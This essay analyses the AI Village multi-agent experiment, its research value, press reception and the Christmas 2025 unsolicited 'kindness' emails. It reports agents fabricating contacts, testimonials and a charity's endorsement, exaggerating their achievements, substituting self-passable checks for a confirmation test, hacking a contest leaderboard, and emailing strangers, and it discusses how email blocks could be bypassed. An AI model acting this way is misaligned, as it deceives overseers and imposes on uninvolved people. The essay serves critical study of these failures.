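The village's supporters disagree about its purpose. Becker, who co-wrote METR's study of how long a task AI can complete, argued for its scientific value in comments under AI Digest's appeal, calling something like the village one of the most interesting "science (not comms!!!)" projects in AI. He found it crazy that AI models were close to maxing out the hardest technical benchmarks yet couldn't pull off basic experiments, and he thought exploring this gap would reveal a lot about their abilities. Jenner donated for similar reasons, and also because he thought watching different models pursue the same goal in the same place gives insight into their personalities. He didn't feel qualified to judge the village as communication. He guessed that its close followers had already picked up useful intuitions about model psychology, and that the challenge was to get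 these into a form others could use.

Larsen also valued the village as a neglected kind of capability evaluation. Other donors to AI Digest gave reasons that had little to do with research. Chen admired Sage's ability to ship good software and liked that the village showed off AI "in a fun, wholesome way", which is close to what the critics complained about. Nanda praised the explainers but did not mention the village. He kept his gift small because Sage had large budgets and he would have wanted to study its finances before giving more.

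Becker praised the village for what it could become. He wrote that it "currently isn't doing a great job at science" because the effective sample was tiny and he did not know how far to trust the set-up to bring out what the models could do. He suspected that other funders, and perhaps Sage's own staff, were not ambitious enough because they saw the village mainly as a communication project.

He was right about the staff. In 2025, Binksmith described the village as primarily a more accessible way to present what AI can already do, and only secondarily as new research. For that reason, Sage had chosen a single continuous run that anyone could follow instead of many experiments and repeats. For a scientist, the single run is the central defect, but it suits an audience because a story with recurring characters is easier to follow than forty parallel copies.

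### What one run can show

To find out how a model tends to behave, a researcher would start many copies from the same point and count how many behaved in a given way. The village has one copy of each model, with one continuing memory. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept misclicking while trying to list a product in its shop. It recorded the failures in its memory as software errors, so it expected the next failed click to be an error too. It lost most of two weeks this way and published a plea for help from "a Trapped AI". Another copy might have done the same, or it might have clicked correctly on the first day and never blamed the software.

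If something happens in the village's only run, the standard 95% confidence interval for how often it would happen in repeat runs is 2.5% to 100%. Running the same village for longer does little to narrow this interval, because each session starts with the memory from the one before.

The agents also affect one another. When o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the others treated it as real, and Tekofsky reports that each lost more than eight hours. The 19 models that passed through the village in 2025 were therefore far from independent tests. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of an agent's model from the effect of the other agents around it. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days with identical roles and starting conditions, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. Outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse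 of the whole population, and agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running the same model in a single-model town. This design is much better than the village's for comparing models, but with only one town for each condition, some of the differences could be due to chance.

One successful run can still prove that an agent can do a task, whereas one failure may only show that the tools were bad. Kapoor and colleagues consider all evaluations of this kind useful for finding out what an agent can do but unsuited to ranking models. Kokotajlo hopes for both kinds of evidence from the village. It can produce real examples of models breaking their makers' rules, but it cannot establish by itself that OpenAI's models are more power-hungry than Anthropic's. Patterns that recur across several models from one company and many different goals, such as the Claude agents' habit of exaggerating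 their achievements, deserve more trust than a single episode, but they still come from one shared history.

Sage has begun to run comparisons with the village. It gave some of the village's goals to single agents, and Tekofsky reports that they were typically about as effective as the whole village. This counts against Kokotajlo's suggestion that teams might manage more than lone agents. When Sage reran a video-game competition without shared messages, agents stuck with the first game they tried and scored lower than in the village, where they had copied one another's choices.

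Sage also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. It found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Agents made many more false claims without any sign of intent in their reasoning.

### Academic use by late 2026

Kapoor and colleagues provide the clearest sign of academic interest. They use the term "open-world evaluations" for long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers judge by reading what the agent did, and they describe ten examples in detail, including the village. They credit it with showing sustained work over several weeks and real improvement in the models of late 2025, alongside persistent hallucination and unproductive loops. They also cite the agents' unsolicited emails as a reason to monitor such experiments as they happen. The group is strong and includes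 researchers from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, but its recognition isn't independent, since Tekofsky is one of the 18 authors.

Kapoor and colleagues credit the agents with more independence than they had, listing people's role in the village as limited to setting it up. But visitors could chat with the agents for the first few months, and Tekofsky describes staff stepping in when agents seemed to give up and when they were about to provide participants in their experiment with misleading information about payment and ethics approval. The paper by Kapoor and colleagues recommends recording exactly when, why and how people intervene.

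In its own first experiment, for example, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers did two practice runs, logged five interventions and judged that only one reflected a failing of the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The experiment cost about $1,000. It was a single run, but readers can tell from the log how much of the success was the agent's. The village would be more useful to researchers if it kept a similar log, which wouldn't require repeat runs.

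No known paper by outside researchers analyses the village's data. Akkil and colleagues compare their simulation with two earlier ones, Stanford's Smallville and the Minecraft-based Project Sid, but not with the village. According to Kokotajlo, Sage had by June 2025 finished a trial for Cooperative AI on "mixed motive" situations, in which agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. He cited it as proof that outside researchers could use the village for their own experiments, but no published result from the trial is known.

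Sage has meanwhile moved some way towards what Becker wanted. The project's newsletter, AI Village, published a piece in March 2026 on whether agents can fool each other, and another in July on what happened when the agents fine-tuned a model to be their leader. These questions are narrower than how much money a group of agents can raise, and the experiments are easier to repeat.

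## Press coverage, outside commentary and the Christmas 2025 emails

The AI Village received its first press coverage within a week of opening. TechCrunch approached Sage, interviewed Binksmith and reported in April 2025 on the agents' first goal, a fundraiser for a charity of their choice. The agents had raised $257 for Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children. Gadget Insiders, a site that relayed the interview, added that most of the money came from people watching the experiment. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* described a Claude model that made profile pictures with ChatGPT and let viewers vote on them, but also agents that stopped for no reason or got distracted by online games.

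The fundraiser ended in May after 38 days with $1,984, according to the village timeline on AI Digest. Helen Keller International got $1,481 of this and the Malaria Consortium $503.

In April 2026, on the village's first anniversary, the agents held another fundraiser, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The donation page (AI Village, 2026) lists a $5,000 target and $505 raised, while AI Digest reports $510. Sage attributes the low total mainly to people being less excited to follow along, as spectators had been the main donors the year before. It also blames the closed chat and the fading novelty of an AI-run fundraiser. If Sage is right, both years' totals mostly reflect the audience's goodwill and are a poor guide to how well AI agents can raise money.

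Other early attention came from people already interested in AI. The YouTuber Wes Roth, unprompted by Sage, featured the village in a video about agent swarms that had 48,000 views by June 2025. Sage had itself approached WIRED and The Deep View about an earlier demonstration on elections. Both interviewed Binksmith, but neither published an article on it.

Binksmith also appeared in mid-2025 on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who work with AI, in the episode *The AI Village*. The host, Nathan Labenz, thought most people imagine adding an agent or two to a world that otherwise stays the same, and he praised the village for exploring what happens when many agents interact. He recalled that AutoGPT and similar systems had accomplished little two years earlier, whereas the village's agents could do at least something. He said that knowing more about today's AI would give people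 "a little healthier fear" of what might come.

Binksmith told less flattering stories about the agents. He said they kept writing Google Docs to share with one another, though they could have typed into their group chat. When he pointed this out, they banned Google Docs and began writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where they couldn't share them.

Larissa Schiavo, who helped run the agents' San Francisco event, volunteered after seeing a tweet about it. She explains in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she mainly thought it sounded interesting and also hoped to learn about the psychology of the models. Unlike Schiavo, the people the agents emailed later that year had not volunteered.

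### Three hundred emails in two weeks

In October 2025, Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents promoted it by emailing charities. The next month, while trying to create a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and that most contained factual errors or made-up information.

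Sage has since corrected that post, which originally said the agents "sent" the emails, a claim critics repeated in December. The post now explains that the agents made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and turned both down, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. They also invented testimonials and player numbers when promoting the puzzle game, though they had no similar misreading to build on. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, sent seven truthful emails.

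Tekofsky wanted to know whether the models were lying, and she found the examples funny. She saw no stated intention to deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning and thought "doublethink" was the most likely explanation, because Opus had recorded both the rejection and the supposed validation in its memory. Her research on honesty was useful, but she treated the emails mainly as data. Sage did not tell the agents to stop emailing strangers until five weeks after her post.

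### The Christmas emails

On 22 December, Binksmith gave the ten agents a new goal, to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents soon replaced this test with one they could pass by themselves, checking that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice and that the number of emails in their sent folder had gone up.

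According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they had counted 157 acts by the end of Christmas Day but had only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of that account, and Sage warns that it may contain mistakes. For example, its opening puts the number of emails in the hundreds, which is hard to reconcile with 157 acts.

The best-known recipient was Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. The fullest reconstruction of what happened is *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) by Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger. He downloaded the data behind the village's public replay and had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search it for Pike's name.

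Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It typed the address, subject and message in three separate computer sessions, then sent the email in a fourth. It had already written that morning to Anders Hejlsberg and to Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language. Other agents thanked the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, Linux creator Linus Torvalds and The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers.

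Pike posted the email on Bluesky with an obscene reply. He accused the people behind AI of ruining the planet and society, yet finding time to "have your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". He said he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

Rich Hickey, creator of the Clojure programming language, got a similar note signed by Claude Haiku 4.5, almost certainly from the village. He responded with *Thanks AI!*, a sarcastic open letter blaming the AI industry for pirating human work, damaging education and eliminating entry-level jobs. He and Pike were angry about much more than an email, but Hickey did conclude from the email that AI agents would flood the remaining channels of communication and make people suspicious of anyone not in the same room.

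Two recipients complained to the agents directly. Software developer Dan Abramov asked Opus to tell the whole village that spamming people was not a kindness, and van Rossum wrote "Stop." Sage's AI-written account puts the discovery of both replies at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which can't be right because Opus didn't email van Rossum until about 18:28. The account also quotes an agent calling the complaints a vindication of Binksmith's "new policy", so the agents probably read them on 26 December, after Sage had stepped in. If so, the emails stopped because of Sage's intervention rather than the complaints.

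### What programmers objected to

Pike's post had drawn 1,237 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News by 26 December, according to a separate thread there, nabla9's *Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). In the main discussion, suralind called thanking someone through an AI model "anything but respectful". Another said the sender hadn't thought the note worth their own time but expected Pike to spend his reading it. Others dismissed the email as harmless or called Pike a hypocrite.

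Some of the anger rested on misunderstandings. One commenter took the emails for a marketing gimmick, and another thought an AI company had ordered them. habryka, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that humans had hardly been involved. He compared the agents to "weird alien children" with their own slightly insane society, and thought this was quite different from someone using AI for personal gain. The emails were therefore not ordinary spam, but his reply doesn't address another commenter's objection to experiments on unwilling participants.

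Willison made that objection more carefully. He builds things with AI agents himself, and he considered the village an interesting test of what leading models do with abstract goals. He objected when it began to waste the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought Tekofsky's November post "completely misses the point" by focusing on the agents' errors, since agents will obviously make mistakes. He faulted Sage for letting them send unsolicited email to real people with no human review, a criticism that would apply even to a perfectly accurate email.

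He also called it a bad design choice to send the emails under the name "Claude Opus 4.5", because he had seen people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Although the email to Pike identified the AI Village in its signature and warned that the sender was an AI system, the confusion was easy to predict because readers notice the sender's name first.

Binksmith replied to Willison on Twitter that Sage wanted to see how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that they need email for this. The agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not "really grappled with" the problem. He expected the time wasted to be minimal, but people had reacted more negatively than Sage predicted. Sage had therefore told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that it should probably have given that instruction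 during the poverty goal.

He was right about the time. If all 157 acts had been emails that each took a minute to read, they would have taken less than three hours. But the short reading time doesn't address Willison's main complaint, that a person should decide whether to contact a stranger. Sending email takes an agent almost no effort, so many projects could each make the same excuse, and the flood Hickey described would still arrive.

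Sage also had plenty of warning, because its staff had written about the earlier emails in November. Its usual practice may help explain the delay. AI Village, the project's newsletter, describes sending perhaps one to four steering messages a week and strongly avoiding intervention so that the agents act autonomously. That is sensible when mistakes affect only the agents' own work, but much harder to defend when the agents are writing to strangers, who would be the first to notice something wrong.

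### Why Sage relied on an instruction

On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They then started planning contributions to open-source software, which could also bother strangers, so 37 minutes later he banned them from commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub.

An instruction works only if the agents interpret it as intended and keep following it. They had just failed to do this with the kindness goal, when they counted acts that nobody had confirmed they appreciated. The new rule was simpler, and Sage put it in the prompt as well as the chat, so the agents would see it again even if it dropped out of their memory files.

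A technical block would be firmer but hard to make complete. Willison at first thought Sage should disable the agents' Google accounts, then realised that the agents could register for free email accounts elsewhere. Preventing that would mean restricting which websites the agents can use, which would also limit much of what the village is supposed to test.

Sage could hold any email to a new address until a member of staff approved it, and use the prompt to forbid workarounds. One Hacker News commenter concluded that removing email would be less effective than telling the agents not to send any, but Sage could combine a restriction with an instruction. This would provide the human review Willison wanted and still let the agents run a shop. It would take staff time and make the village a little less autonomous, but an agent's draft would show its intentions almost as well as a sent email.

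The ban on unsolicited email did not end the agents' public appeals. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the village's agents, asked for donations to Doctors Without Borders in a post on a version of the Effective Altruism Forum for bots. A public post is easier to ignore than a personal email, and it doesn't require finding anyone's address. No public count shows how well the agents have followed the ban.

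### Incompetence, nuisance or a look at the future

Gizmodo used the Christmas emails to mock the whole project. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, Hawking called them a welcome reminder that the singularity, the point at which AI advances beyond human control, was not close. He compared the $1,984 raised for charity with the "astronomical" cost of creating and training the models, and noted that the total did not seem to have risen since. But Sage had ended the fundraiser in May, so there was no reason to expect a rise. AI companies also trained the models for other purposes, so the village's own running costs would be a fairer comparison.

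Hawking also quoted Binksmith's defence that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important", and replied "Hurrah!" Readers would have come away thinking that AI agents were useless and annoying, which is close to the impression some of the village's supporters had feared its clumsy agents would give.

*F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, an article on the Linux site It's FOSS, was kinder to the village, calling the project very interesting, but it sided with Pike about the email. It then turned to children watching meaningless AI videos and the rising price of computer memory, and concluded that AI is a nuisance whatever the agents can do.

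Indytrendy's early 2026 feature *Bot on earth?*, apparently a repost from the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, came closest to conveying what Sage hopes people will learn. It contrasted Gemini's melodrama with Claude's self-praise, and described agents that used a chess engine to choose their moves in a tournament and others that hacked the leaderboard of a hacking contest to mark their tasks complete. It concluded that AI was improving rapidly but unevenly, and asked whether people would ever fully control it. Binksmith's answer was that "we can't reliably control the behaviour of AI models." The feature did not mention the Christmas emails, which would have illustrated his point well.

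Kozobarich was more patient with the agents' failures in her *Asterisk* essay. She treats the village as a messy social habitat where researchers can look for problems that teams of agents may also have in workplaces. She calls herself an outside field observer, but AI Digest's *Village blog* lists a guest post she co-wrote about Gemini's "drama and dysfunction". This makes her a less detached witness than Hawking or Willison.

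Her main subject is memory. When an agent condenses its notes, it may forget something and repeat the work. It may also keep a conclusion but lose the doubts about it, so that "I checked the document thoroughly" is later treated as fact even if the check was incomplete. Other agents can then adopt the error and build on it. The agents seem aware of the danger and leave themselves handoff notes, essays and even poems, but they rarely reread them. They write onboarding guides without directing newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later have to learn again. Sage gave them a way to search the village's history, but that did not solve the problem.

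Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world where they could leave written artifacts for others. Information became more stable when later agents read, changed and combined earlier agents' artifacts, but unused artifacts contributed little.

Her account only partly explains the false claims about Heifer, because Opus 4.1 still had the rejection in its memory when it wrote the opposite. Her account better fits what happened after the Christmas emails. After Sage stopped the emails, the agents wrote a field guide to "consent-centric kindness", with appendices and a decision tree, and Sage's AI-written account praised them for learning so fast. If the agents treated the guide like their other records, the line Sage added to their prompt probably did far more than the guide to protect strangers from unwanted email.
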